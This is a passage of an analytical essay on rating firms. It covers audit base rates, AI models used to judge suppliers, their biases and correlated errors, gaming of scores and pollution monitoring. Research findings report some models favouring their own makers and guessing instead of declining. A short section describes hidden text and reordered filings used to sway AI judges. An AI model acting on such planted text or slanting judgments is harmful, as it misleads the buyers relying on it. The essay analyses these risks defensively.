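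The most reliable remedy is to inspect some firms at random, whatever their scores, as the Stanford researchers recommend. Regulators then learn how often low-scoring and high-scoring firms break the rules, and firms with low risk scores can't assume they won't be inspected. The drawback is that some visits will find nothing while inspections of known offenders are delayed. Another remedy, suggested by the hazardous waste test, is to try the model in the field before relying on it. The hazardous waste model's training data covered only about 2% of sites, yet it did better than expected, which nobody could have known without the test.

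### When failures are rare

Even a score without these biases can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a buyer has 4,000 suppliers and 1% of them, or 40, will seriously break their contracts next year. The buyer uses a test that correctly flags 90% of those 40 and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad suppliers | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Good suppliers | 198 | 3,762 | 3,960 |
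| Total | 234 | 3,766 | 4,000 |

The test raises 36 true alarms and 198 false ones, so a flagged supplier has only a 15% chance of being bad. In general, if p is the share of bad suppliers, c the share of these that the test catches and f the share of good ones it wrongly flags,

chance that a flagged supplier is bad = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f).

This chance would be about 82% with the same test if a fifth of all suppliers were bad. A vendor who reports only that the test catches 90% of bad suppliers leaves out what the buyer most needs to know. Overall accuracy is no better a guide. When 1% of suppliers are bad, this test is right about 95% of the time, but a buyer who never flagged anyone would be right 99% of the time.

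The test's usefulness depends on what the buyer does with flagged suppliers. If the buyer audits them, it can find 36 of the 40 bad suppliers by checking fewer than 6% of all suppliers, whereas 234 random audits would find about two. If it drops them without checking, it loses more than five good suppliers for each bad one.

A second test that is as good as the first and makes independent errors will flag about 32 of the 36 bad suppliers again but only about ten of the 198 good ones, so roughly three in four suppliers flagged twice will be bad. Independent errors are hard to get, though, because two raters may buy the same faulty data, and two language models may misread a document in the same way. In the worst case, the second test flags all 198 good suppliers again, and the buyer becomes more confident without learning anything.

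## Language models as judges of firms

Sustainability reports often run to hundreds of pages, and a buyer with 4,000 suppliers doesn't have the staff to read them all. A language model can, along with court filings and local news. This is the best reason to use one as a judge, because otherwise the buyer has to rely on questionnaires and certificates, or look closely only at the suppliers it already worries about.

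A model can also apply the same written instruction to every firm, which people find hard. A rating agency could use a model to limit the rater effect, in which one opinion of a company influences all its scores. It could send the model only the pages on labour, ask for a labour score, and start a new session for the next topic. Hiring a separate analyst for each topic at each company would hardly be practical.

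Italy's unexpected ban on ChatGPT offers some evidence that models help people judge companies. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (Li and Yu, 2025) describes a study by Bertomeu and colleagues that compared Italian stock analysts with foreign analysts who covered the same firms. After the ban, the Italians issued fewer and less accurate forecasts. But they had used ChatGPT as an aid rather than letting it decide.

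Models can now forecast about as well as professionals. In the spring 2026 tournament run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, 173 bots answered 297 scored questions, and the professionals finished only slightly ahead. In the summer, according to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), a team of ten professionals led the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap had been 20 points in spring 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion about people with exceptional forecasting records.

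A well-built AI judge may well estimate a supplier's bankruptcy risk competently, because a bankruptcy either happens or doesn't, like the events in these contests. The contests are much weaker evidence about ESG ratings or compliance grades, where there is no such event to predict.

### Mistakes about long reports

An AI judge first has to get the facts right. *ESG-Bench* tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 270 questions about 94 sustainability reports. Doctoral students with relevant expertise judged 46.7% of the answers correct and 34.8% incomplete. Another 15.6% contained invented or unsupported information, and in 3% of cases the model replied that the report had no answer when it did. The researchers varied the wording of the questions partly to provoke mistakes, so a rater who uses carefully tested questions should see fewer. A newer model should also make fewer.

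Incomplete answers may be a more serious problem than invented ones. A reviewer can catch an invented accident by looking for it on the page the model cites. If the report mentions three accidents and the model finds only one, the citation is correct, and the reviewer has to read the rest of the report to find the other two.

Training can prevent many of these errors. The researchers trained three small models to find the relevant passage and decide whether it answered the question before replying. One of them, Llama 3.2 3B, went from 76% to 96% correct on 300 test questions. When the passage contained no answer, it correctly replied "not provided" 99% of the time, up from 84%. But the passages in this dataset were only a few pages long on average, so the models didn't have to search a whole report.

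The EU Taxonomy, a classification of economic activities that can count as environmentally sustainable, is a harder test. Many large companies must report what share of their turnover, capital spending and operating costs comes from activities on the list. Schmoll and Jatowt (2025), in *Automated Analysis of Sustainability Reports*, tested five models, including Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, on 190 companies' reports for 2023. They removed the section with the official figures, so the models had to predict them from the rest of each report. The predictions for turnover were off by 30 percentage points on average, and giving every company the average figure would have been more accurate.

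This shows that the models were bad at predicting the figures, which is a different task from copying them. The researchers used Gemini 2.0 Flash to extract the official figures from the reports, then checked the results by hand.

The models did somewhat better at naming the activities. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best results when given only basic facts such as a company's name, industry and size. It found about half of the activities the companies had reported, but only 27% of those it named were right. Three of the models were also tested with the full reports, and all three did worse overall than with just the company's name. Even with a report, a model can draw much of its answer from what it already associates with the name, so a rater might wrongly assume that it is judging the report.

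The models' stated confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. When Gemini 2.5 Flash read the full report, its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 68 percentage points. A buyer who sent only the low-confidence cases to a person for review would miss many of the mistakes. Schmoll and Jatowt point out that companies calculate their figures from internal information that a model can't see, so nobody should have expected perfect answers.

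Results still vary widely among models. In *ESGPT*, Lee and Kim (2026) tested 35 models on 9,514 items, which ranged from recognising ESG topics to judging how much an event matters. Their own small model, trained on ESG material, beat much larger GPT and DeepSeek models but still got only 67% right overall.

Some of these errors are debatable. One item required the models to rate the ESG impact of A.P. Møller's purchase of Faerch, which makes recyclable food packaging. The official answer was "high", but the DeepSeek model chose "medium" and the GPT model "low", and a sensible person could defend any of the three. Lee and Kim also describe a clearer mistake by SusGen-GPT, a model that writes sustainability reports. It suggested that the oil company Petrobras's anti-corruption programme probably covered climate risks too. An AI judge that made this mistake would credit a company with climate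 oversight it may not have.

Models also differ in how often they guess when they don't know a fact. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, calculates how often a model guessed instead of declining to answer, out of the questions it didn't answer correctly. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gives rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gives a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

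These rates cover only the questions a model doesn't know the answer to, so they aren't overall error rates. A model that knows 90 answers out of 100 and guesses at half of the rest gives five wrong answers, about as many as a model that knows 50 and guesses at 11% of the rest. But a model is likely to know very little about a small supplier, and then its tendency to guess matters a great deal. MSCI gives a fixed score to companies that don't publish their injury rate, under a rule that anyone can look up. If a model guesses the rate, the guess looks like any other figure in the file.

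### Built-in beliefs about ESG

A model can read a report correctly and still judge it by standards that the rater didn't choose. Li and Yu tested for such standards by giving ten models questions from two existing surveys, one of professional fund managers and one of American retail investors. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Mistral, and the newest was GPT-5. The researchers told each model to answer as a fund manager or retail investor at the time of the original survey, and asked each question 100 times.

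| Question | People surveyed | People's average | Models' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank of environmental and social performance among six sources of a company's value (1 is most important) | Fund managers | 5.01 | 4.63 |
| Financial importance of greenhouse gas emissions (0 to 4) | Fund managers | 2.50 | 3.41 |
| Expected share performance of companies with good environmental and social records (−2 to +2) | Fund managers | +0.57 | +1.19 |
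| The same for companies with bad records | Fund managers | −0.70 | −1.22 |
| Expected yearly return of an ESG portfolio | Retail investors | 5.20% | 6.60% |
| Share who say the main reason to invest in ESG is that it's right | Retail investors | 24% | 61% |

On average, the models ranked ESG as more important than the investors did, but this tendency was weaker in the newer models. GPT-4 gave environmental and social performance an average rank of 4.3, while GPT-5 ranked it 5.23, slightly less important than the fund managers ranked it. The tendency may be even weaker, or gone, in the models that raters use now.

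Li and Yu also stress that the models' answers were more uniform than people's. This is partly because they set the models' randomness as low as they could, so asking one model a question 100 times was more like asking one person 100 times than asking 100 people. The models' agreement on direction is more informative, since all ten, from five companies, expected firms with good records to outperform.

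The survey had no questions about real companies, so it doesn't show that a model would rate any of them too generously. A judge who thinks emissions matter a lot may well be stricter about them. If these beliefs affect scores at all, they might widen the gap between clean and dirty companies without raising the average.

In a second part of the study, which is closer to real decisions, Li and Yu used detection software to look for AI-written text in more than 36,000 reports by stock analysts from 2023 and 2024. Once analysts had started to use AI, they became more likely to recommend companies with high ESG scores and slightly less optimistic about those with low scores. However, the analysts chose when to start, so something else may have changed their views at about the same time. The ESG scores came from existing data, so the result concerns share recommendations and provides little evidence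 of how a model would produce an ESG rating.

### Names, fame and home country

Researchers have known since at least 2023 that a company's name can influence a model. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026) cites work from that year in which company names interfered with a model's reading of financial news. *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (2025) found that seven models consistently favoured particular investments, such as Apple shares.

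*Your AI, Not Your View* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a company's name affects a model's judgment when the evidence is balanced. The researchers gave six models equal amounts of invented good and bad news about each of 427 large American companies, and had each model choose between buying and selling the company's shares ten times. They scored each set of ten choices from 0, for five buys and five sells, to 1, for the same choice every time. DeepSeek-V3 averaged 0.86 for the largest quarter of the companies and 0.67 for the smallest. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.43 and 0.40, and its scores did not differ significantly by company size.

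Lee and colleagues conclude that most of the models favoured large companies. Their score doesn't quite show this, because it counts ten sells the same as ten buys. It does show that several models leaned more strongly towards either buying or selling when the company was one of the largest. The smallest companies in the test were still in the S&P 500 share index, so the test doesn't show how a model treats a firm that hardly appears in its training text.

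*Your AI, On a Dial* (Park, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) used a similar test that recorded the direction of each choice. On balanced evidence, Llama 4 Scout chose to buy about 81% of the time and Qwen3-8B about 79%. Gemma 4 12B and Mistral Small 24B bought almost exactly half the time, so a bias towards buying is avoidable.

Shifting a single value inside the model also removed the bias, which changed about 30% of Qwen's decisions. In a further test, Qwen searched companies' earnings calls and wrote investment memos. With its bias removed, the share of its searches that looked for bad news rose by 88%, and its memos used more of the bad news it found. The original bias is hard to notice because a reviewer could check every fact in a memo written with the bias without learning that the model had mostly looked for good news.

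A company's home country can also affect how a model judges it. Cao, Wang and Yi (2026), in *When LLMs Go Abroad*, compared an American and a Chinese model on Chinese companies and found that the American one was more optimistic and less accurate. In slides presented in June, Wang, Cao and Yi (2026) identify the models as ChatGPT 4.1 and DeepSeek R1. Boing Boing's news item *Harvard* reports that ChatGPT's price forecasts were 12.5% higher than DeepSeek's and its errors were 13% larger.

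Cao and colleagues trace the gap to news coverage. It was smaller for companies that also list their shares abroad, and it disappeared when the researchers gave ChatGPT the Chinese news. A buyer with foreign suppliers can therefore fix much of the problem by giving the model local sources. This won't work for a supplier that no newspaper writes about, and the model may then treat a lack of news as a clean record.

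Some models are also lenient towards the companies that made them. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven AI companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were milder about their own makers than about the other companies. Finke and Casper found no evidence of this for Google, Meta or Alibaba, and they don't know whether any developer intended the effect. Few raters need to grade an AI company, but those that do shouldn't rely on that company's model alone.

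Details that have nothing to do with a firm can change a model's verdict on it. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) tested eleven models on pairs of cases that were identical except for one detail. In finance, changing an analyst's credentials reversed about 23% of the recommendations, and changing the framing reversed about 20%. Credentials may be weak evidence, but framing shouldn't matter. Each figure comes from only about 110 pairs, so the true rates could be several points higher or lower.

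Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, found that three leading models gave the same document different scores when he renamed the file. His study concerned peer review, but a model that rates firms also receives files with names. Documents scored higher with a label that referred to a person than with no label. Otherwise the direction and size of the effect depended on the document, so a rater can't correct scores by a fixed amount, but it can give every file the same neutral name.

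### Whether repeated runs agree

A model can also give different verdicts on the same file. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) measured this by having a model make three forecasts for each of 6,075 survey responses. About 96% of the variance in the forecasts came from differences between the responses, and only about 4% from differences between runs on the same response.

This is a good result, but a firm near a threshold may still pass in one run and fail in the next. Suppose a supplier score behaves in the same way and has a standard deviation, a measure of typical spread, of 10 points across all suppliers. The standard deviation between runs for one supplier is then √0.04 × 10 = 2 points. If the pass mark is 65, a supplier that averages 80 will practically always pass, while one that averages 66 will fail about three runs in ten if the variation follows a bell curve.

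In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the evidence was evenly balanced, and GPT-4.1 scored about 0.42, which corresponds to a split of roughly seven to three. Ten coin tosses would score about 0.25 on average, so the model was only moderately more consistent than chance. Balanced evidence gives no reason to choose either side, so this inconsistency is not necessarily a fault, but it becomes one if a buyer runs the model once and treats the answer as settled.

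Running the model several times and averaging the results reduces this kind of error cheaply, and the buyer can see from a wide spread which firms a person should examine. Averaging does not reduce errors that the model makes every time, such as a bias towards a famous name.

### One model, many buyers

Errors that a model repeats are especially serious when many buyers use it. Suppose ten buyers check the same 1,000 sound suppliers, and each buyer's check wrongly rejects 5% of them. The table shows how many suppliers would be in each position if the ten checks were independent, and if all ten buyers used one model that always gave the same answer.

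| Buyers that reject the supplier | Independent checks | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 599 | 950 |
| One | 315 | 0 |
| Two to nine | 86 | 0 |
| All ten | 0 | 50 |

Both cases produce about 500 wrong rejections. With independent checks, the chance that all ten buyers reject a particular sound supplier is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion, and most suppliers lose at most one customer. With the shared model, 50 suppliers lose all ten customers. A buyer can't tell from its own records which case it is in, because it wrongly rejects 5% of sound suppliers either way.

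In practice, buyers who share a model will give it different instructions, documents and thresholds, so their errors won't match perfectly. They could also choose models from different companies, but this may help less than they expect. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, recorded daily calls from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 American stocks between February and November 2026. When all three made a call on the same stock, at least 95% of the results were unanimous recommendations to buy. The correlation between their errors, ρ, was 0.96. Zhang converts this into an effective number of independent voters,

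n = 3 / (1 + 2ρ) = 3 / 2.92 ≈ 1.03.

Asking three models was therefore hardly better than asking one. The majority answer was right 59.9% of the time, whereas it would have been right 64.9% of the time if the models' errors had been independent.

The figure of 1.03 probably exaggerates the problem. Zhang doesn't count advice to hold a stock as a call, and more than a quarter of DeepSeek's calls were recommendations to sell. Most of these must have come when at least one of the other models made no call, so the calculation leaves out much of the disagreement. The study also covers only one market, and mostly technology stocks. But Zhang cites research by Kim and colleagues on more than 300 models, which found that the models' errors were substantially correlated. The correlation was highest among the larger and more accurate models, so better models won't necessarily solve the problem.

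Defenders of shared models can reply that buyers already share ratings made by people and formulas. Every lender that made the SBA's small loans had to start with the same FICO score, and S&P, Moody's and Fitch were all wrong about Enron. A shared model might be an improvement. If it wrongly rejected only 1% of sound suppliers, ten of the 1,000 would lose every customer, but the ten buyers would make 100 wrong rejections in total instead of 500. Correcting the one model would also fix the mistake for all ten buyers.

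This reply is convincing for credit ratings, which already agree almost perfectly. It is weaker for ESG ratings, which disagree so much that a company with a bad grade from one rater can often find investors who follow another. If those raters all came to rely on the same two or three models, companies would lose that option, even though nobody had shown that the models were right. A company also usually knows which agency rated it, but it may be rejected by ten buyers without realising that they all relied on the same model.

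A model that sees human ratings may largely repeat them rather than check them independently. *Fin-Bias* (2026) found that models' verdicts agreed with analysts' significantly more often when the analysts' reports included a rating, and it warns that even fake opinions can have this effect. A buyer who wants a second opinion should therefore remove existing ratings from the file first.

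## Gaming

Gaming means raising a score without improving what it is meant to measure. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that notices that children from homes with many books do well. If the school admits pupils by the number of books their parents own, parents can buy books that nobody will read. Companies can similarly raise their scores with policies and certificates that don't change how they operate.

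### Improvement, presentation and gaming

A firm games its score when it makes the score less accurate or keeps an inaccurate score from being corrected. It can raise its score without gaming by improving its conduct, such as by replacing a dangerous machine, or by presenting itself more clearly. The factory owner who checks every machine but keeps no records would get a better EcoVadis score if she wrote the checks down. Her conduct would be the same, but the new score would be more accurate because the old one was too low.

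The line between improvement and gaming is blurred when a firm makes a real change only for the points. Berg and colleagues found that ESG scores behave almost like weighted sums, so one can calculate how much more carbon dioxide a company could emit without lowering its score if it added one woman to its board. If the company does both and she has influence, it has improved in one respect and got worse in another. If the other directors ignore her, the appointment earns points without improving the company, but a rater that counts board seats can't tell the two cases apart.

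A company can choose a report format to help AI systems read it or to hide information from them. IR Impact's *How can IROs increase annual report visibility in generative AI?* (2026) describes a study of 20 listed European companies. AI systems cited companies with annual reports in HTML, the format of ordinary web pages, 3.05 times as often as companies that relied mainly on PDFs, and answers about the HTML group were more accurate (71% against 54%). The article's author runs a company that took part in the research, and firms that publish in HTML may differ in other ways. Using a format that makes answers more accurate is good presentation, but it would be gaming to publish profits in HTML and leave the accident record in a scanned PDF in the hope that the model would miss it.

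The order of a document can also inform or mislead. Chin, Liu and Moffitt (2026), in *Voluntary Disclosure Through the Prominence of Risk Factors in the 10-K*, found that American companies tend to list their more serious risks near the top, so readers can use a risk's position to predict whether it will become a real problem. A company could therefore mislead readers by burying its worst risk halfway down, even if every sentence were true. Companies already try to steer human readers through formatting, using bullet points and boldface to draw attention to good news and away from bad, according to Tippie College of Business' *Professor Scott Asay's research unveils formatting tricks in earnings disclosures* (2025).

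### When gaming pays

Let q be a firm's quality, measured on the same scale as the score, and t the score it needs. The firm can add g points by appearance alone, at a cost of c(g), and passing is worth B. A firm with q of at least t has no reason to game. Any other firm needs t − q extra points, so it games when

B > c(t − q).

Firms just below the threshold have the most reason to game the score because they need the fewest points. But a large enough benefit can make it worthwhile for a firm to close a wide gap. For example, if a score of 65 lowered the interest rate on a firm's debt by half a percentage point for a year, a firm with a lot of debt could save enough to justify the effort.

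| | Small firm | Large firm |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | $1 million | $100 million |
| Benefit of passing | $5,000 | $500,000 |
| Cost of each added point | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| Widest gap worth closing | 2.5 points | 25 points |
| Quality above which the firm passes | 62.5 | 40 |

A large firm of quality 45 would pass, while a small firm of quality 60 would fail. The large firm would pass because its benefit is a hundred times as great, though each point costs it ten times as much. In practice the large firm's advantage may be smaller, since a well-known company has more to lose if somebody exposes it.

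If the rater raised the pass mark to 90, large firms would again need a quality of more than 65 to pass. But a large firm of quality 70, which already deserved to pass, would have to spend $400,000 on appearances, and a small firm would need a quality of more than 87.5. Setting separate pass marks for large and small firms would fix the problem for small firms, but the large firm would still have to spend the $400,000.

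### Two results about rewarding what can be measured

Strategic classification is the study of how to choose a rule in anticipation of how people will respond to it. Hardt and colleagues describe it as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule that accepts (+1) or rejects (−1) each input. Contestant sees the rule and may change an input from x to y at a cost of c(x, y). Going from −1 to +1 is a gain of 2, so Contestant makes the change only if it costs less than 2. Jury tries to maximize the probability that its decision on the input it receives is correct for the original input.

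They prove that Jury can do well if the cost is "separable", meaning that it has the form

c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}.

An efficient algorithm can then use labelled examples to learn a rule whose accuracy is, with high probability, as close as Jury likes to the best any rule could achieve against gaming. The costs in the table have this form for firms of one size, since each point costs the same wherever the firm starts. For costs in general, even closely approximating the best accuracy is NP-hard, so no efficient method can do it in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that, under a similar assumption, no efficient method can always find even a local optimum, meaning a rule that no small change would improve.

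This model treats every change as gaming because Jury has to be right about the original input. If a factory responded to the rule by becoming safer and Jury accepted it, the acceptance would count as a mistake. A government that publishes compliance scores partly to make firms behave better needs a different model.

*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, shows how rewards can do harm even if nobody fakes anything. In their example, a contractor divides his attention between a task that the employer can measure and one that it can't measure at all. His cost depends only on his total effort, and he would do some work without a bonus. The employer gets nothing of value if he completely neglects the unmeasured task. Any bonus would draw all his attention to the measured task. Holmström and Milgrom prove that, among pay schemes that are linear in measured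 performance, the best is therefore a fixed wage with no bonus, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

A contract that depends on a score works much like a bonus. A buyer that rewards documented safety training but can't see what happens on the factory floor may get better documents and less safety. But this result assumes that the unmeasured task is essential and that it competes with the measured one for the same attention. Where training also makes people work more safely, rewarding it is sensible.

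### Zhejiang's missing points

Lin and Milhaupt report averages for Zhejiang's listed companies that can be used to roughly estimate where a company had most to gain. In the table, Social Responsibility is the category that gives credit for awards, charity and volunteering.

| | Maximum | Average | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Responsibility | 185 | 70.8 | 114.2 |
| The other four categories together | 815 | 793.6 | 21.4 |
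| Total | 1,000 | 864.4 | 135.6 |

About 84% of the points the average company was missing were in Social Responsibility. It would gain about 21 points by stopping every offence and paying every debt, but could gain more than five times as many through awards and charity. Without its Social Responsibility points, it would have fallen two grades, from "excellent" to "average".

This shows where points were available, but the model also depends on how hard each point was to earn, which nobody has measured. A government award may take years to win, and 21 points for better compliance might be easier to earn than 21 points for charity. Some firms were also far from average. One with a score of 541 must have lost at least 274 points in the other four categories, so it could have gained many points by obeying the law.

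The calculation shows even less about what companies did. The average company had almost none of the available charity points, which suggests that few were donating to raise their scores at that time. Lin and Milhaupt mention companies and wealthy founders who promised large gifts to social causes. But those promises followed the Communist Party's campaign for "common prosperity", and the donors might have made them even without a score. Scores are concentrated between 850 and 900, just above the threshold for "excellent". Companies may have been aiming for that threshold, but clean records and a few awards would produce the same scores.

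Lin and Milhaupt leave open whether firms will game the system. A proper test would need scores over several years, to see whether companies just below 850 began to donate more than those just above it. It is also debatable whether donating for points would count as gaming. It would if the score is supposed to measure compliance, but if the government wants donations, the company is responding as intended.

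### Filings written for machines

Better evidence comes from the United States, where listed companies must file annual and quarterly reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Automated downloads of these reports rose from 360,861 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016, according to *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023). To test whether companies had noticed, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in an earlier presentation of the same research, treated any internet address that downloaded more than 50 companies' filings in a day as a machine. They used such downloads to estimate how much of a machine audience each company could expect.

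Companies that expected more machine readers wrote filings that were easier for software to process, for example by including tables that it could separate from the text. This is ordinary good presentation, but these companies also changed their word choice. Investors' software often judged the tone of a filing by counting negative words, and for years the usual list came from a general dictionary compiled at Harvard. In 2011, Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a list made for finance, which many algorithms adopted. Companies with large machine audiences began to avoid the words on the new list only after it was published, and they did not start avoiding the words on the Harvard list.

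This timing is persuasive. If these companies had just been doing better, they would probably have used fewer negative words of both kinds. The same companies also cut back on words associated with lawsuits and uncertainty. Loughran and McDonald had found that such words predicted trouble, including fraud and legal claims, so avoiding them could make the software's predictions worse. A later version of *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* found a stronger effect among companies that needed outside finance and those that faced less risk of being sued. This fits the model, in which companies that need finance have a larger B and those less likely to be sued have a lower c(g).

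If the count of negative words was supposed to measure a company's prospects, companies were raising their scores without improving their prospects. The study doesn't show that anyone was deceived, however. A company can replace "claimant" with a plainer word and still report the lawsuit, and investors may have adjusted for the new style.

Swapping words should work less well on a language model, which can recognise bad news in many forms. Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026) reports that some companies draft their filings so that models are more likely to miss or play down bad news, though it names none of them. It also describes a University of Chicago class in which students try to get a more favourable response from a model by reordering the sections of a filing without rewriting them. This can work because some models give less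 weight to the middle of a document. Other students then try to undo the bias. A rater could check for it by having the model read the sections in several orders and seeing whether the score changes.

Hidden text is a cruder and clearly dishonest method. *PhantomLint* (2025) reports text in CVs and academic papers that is invisible to human readers and meant to influence an AI's verdict.

In *The Risks of Algorithm-Written MD&As* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025), Keren Bar-Hava of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem tried to measure the change in company filings. She had ChatGPT and Gemini score 80 management discussions from 20 large American companies. A management discussion is the part of an annual report in which executives explain the results. One score measured how much the text seemed written for machines, and the other measured signs of manipulation. By 2024, more than 60% of the companies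 scored high on both.

Her sample is small, and a neat structure and an impersonal tone are weak evidence of who a text is written for. She also found more signs of manipulation at companies with poor results. That finding is partly a product of her method, because one of the signs is upbeat language despite poor results.

*More Than Human* examined earnings calls from 2015 to 2024 and found that AI-written language was more positive but didn't appear to help managers mislead investors. Managers with stronger reasons to mislead used it less. Esade's *When AI writes risk* describes risk disclosures that became easier to read with AI's help but also more alike and less specific to the company. A rater would learn less from these disclosures even if companies weren't trying to hide anything.

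Companies can also respond to machine readers by disclosing less. *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing* compared companies before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Those followed by analysts with technical backgrounds, who were more likely to use AI, cut their voluntary forecasts by 19.8% relative to the average. The researchers suggest that a model may invent a forecast for a company that issues none, which makes the company's silence less conspicuous. They acknowledge other possible explanations, such as AI giving investors access to other private information.

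### Cleaner air on monitoring days

A firm or government may behave well only while somebody is measuring its behaviour. Volkswagen did this with software that reduced its diesel cars' emissions during laboratory tests. Such behaviour is usually hard to detect because nobody has measurements from other times.

Many American air-quality monitors used to measure particle pollution only every sixth day, on dates that the Environmental Protection Agency published in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) compared those days with the others using data from satellites, which passed over every day. From 2001 to 2013, the satellites detected 1.6% less pollution near these monitors on monitoring days than on other days. The gap was over 7% when a county's recent pollution had come close to the legal limit, and almost zero when the same county's air had recently been good. There was no gap around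 monitors that ran every day, and the gap disappeared where a monitor had shut down for good, so weather is unlikely to explain the pattern.

Regulators used the monitors to judge counties, so the study doesn't show that any particular factory was cheating. Local governments may have helped coordinate the reductions, since they face federal penalties if the county fails. On monitoring days, they were 10% more likely to issue public warnings asking residents to pollute less. Large gaps were also more common in places with many wood-product manufacturers, which often run below full capacity and so can reschedule their work.

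Local governments can also interfere with the pollution monitor itself. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) studied a monitor in Jersey City that took 33% fewer samples on days with pollution alerts. The paper also examined more than 1,300 monitors across the country and found clusters with similar patterns in 14 metropolitan areas.

### Testing the defences

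Zou's study exposed the gap with outside data from a satellite. This worked because polluters had no reason to manage what the satellite measured, which might change if regulators used satellites to decide on penalties. The satellite Zou used passed over at about 10:30 each morning, so a factory could learn to pollute in the afternoon.

China's experience shows how difficult it is to keep data independent. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) found that reported levels of PM10, a kind of particle pollution, rose by 35% immediately after the government automated its air monitors. The earlier readings had evidently been too low. *Informed Enforcement* found that real-time monitors also led to more enforcement against local firms and less pollution overall.

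But some cities still tampered with the automated stations, for example by spraying water near the sensors. In 2016 the central government therefore handed the stations to six private companies. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) found that cities then became more likely to give other contracts to the company that ran their stations. After a city did this, its stations reported less pollution, but satellites detected no change. The paper estimates that the arrangement undid between 65% and 130% of any improvement from the reform in these cities. An outside source therefore needs to be financially independent of the rated party, as well as independent of its staff.

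**Random checks** are the obvious answer to a published schedule. Daily monitoring would also work, but it costs about $41,000 a year per monitor, compared with $21,000 for monitoring every sixth day. Monitoring on the same number of days, chosen at random, would cost less than daily monitoring, although the agency had avoided it partly because of the administrative cost. The check also has to remain a surprise until the measurement is complete, because a factory that gets an hour's warning at the gate can still hand out helmets.

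**Changing the indicators** makes preparation more expensive. Suppose the rater in the earlier example has four possible indicators and picks one at random after firms have prepared. A large firm that wants to be sure of passing must buy points on all four, at a combined $80,000 a point, so the widest gap worth closing falls from 25 points to 6.25. Preparing for only one cuts its chance of benefiting to a quarter of what it was, which gives the same limit. But honest firms with uneven records may pass or fail by luck, and scores are harder to compare from year to year.

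A new indicator also loses its advantage once firms know about it. Firms adjusted to the 2011 word list, and the later version of Cao's study found a similar response after the 2018 release of BERT, an early language model.

**Penalties** work on false evidence if the rater checks often enough. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, add them to Hardt and colleagues' approach. Without checks, a rater can only reduce the weight of an indicator that is easy to fake, which hurts honest firms that do well on it. With checks, it can keep the indicator. A firm has no reason to fake when

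pΔ ≥ D,

where p is the chance of detection, Δ is the difference between being accepted and being caught, and D is what the firm saves by faking instead of qualifying honestly.

In their main example, converted into dollars, a contract is worth $100,000, and a firm caught faking loses it and pays a $100,000 fine, so the loss from being caught, Δ, is $200,000. The firm can qualify by earning a credential for $60,000 or by faking its asset figures for $20,000, so the saving from faking, D, is $40,000. If the rater detects 5% of fakes, the expected loss is $10,000 and the firm fakes. If it detects 40%, the expected loss is $80,000 and the firm earns the credential. The turning point is a detection rate of 20%. A cheaper credential also helps. If it cost $30,000, a detection rate of 5% would be enough.

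Checking beyond that point does harm, because audits sometimes accuse honest firms. Frequent checks with mild penalties can have the same deterrent effect as rare checks with severe ones. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that a rater that isn't harmed by false accusations prefers rare checks and severe penalties, while a planner who takes that harm into account prefers frequent checks and mild penalties. Taylor & Sons failed because of a single false entry in an official register, which is a good reason to side with the planner.

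Penalties for false evidence also do not apply to much of the gaming described above, because a company can avoid a list of negative words, or move its worst news to the middle of a filing, without writing anything false.

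## Opacity

Many raters keep their methods secret so that firms can't game them. A firm may also not know that it has a score, which data the rater used, or who acts on the result.

Each gap leaves the supplier with a different problem. If it doesn't know it has a score, it can't ask about it. If it can't see the data, it won't discover that two of the fines listed belong to another company. If it doesn't know the method, it can't tell whether to spend on punctuality or safety. And if it doesn't know who uses the score, it can't tell whether it lost a contract because of the score.

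### What firms can find out

| | Does the firm know its score? | Which data? | How combined? | Who acts on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's general score | Depends on the region | Types of record are public | National standard gives no weights | Officials and banks, rarely visible case by case |
| Cybersecurity rating | Sometimes only if a customer mentions it | Visible on request, often disputed | Public in outline | Any subscriber |
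| Refinitiv's ESG score | Usually | Mostly the firm's own disclosures | Partly secret | Any subscriber |
| US Defense Department's SPRS | Yes | Yes | Formulas are public | The contracting officer |
| A buyer's AI judge | Only if the buyer says so | Only if the buyer says so | No stated weights | The buyer |

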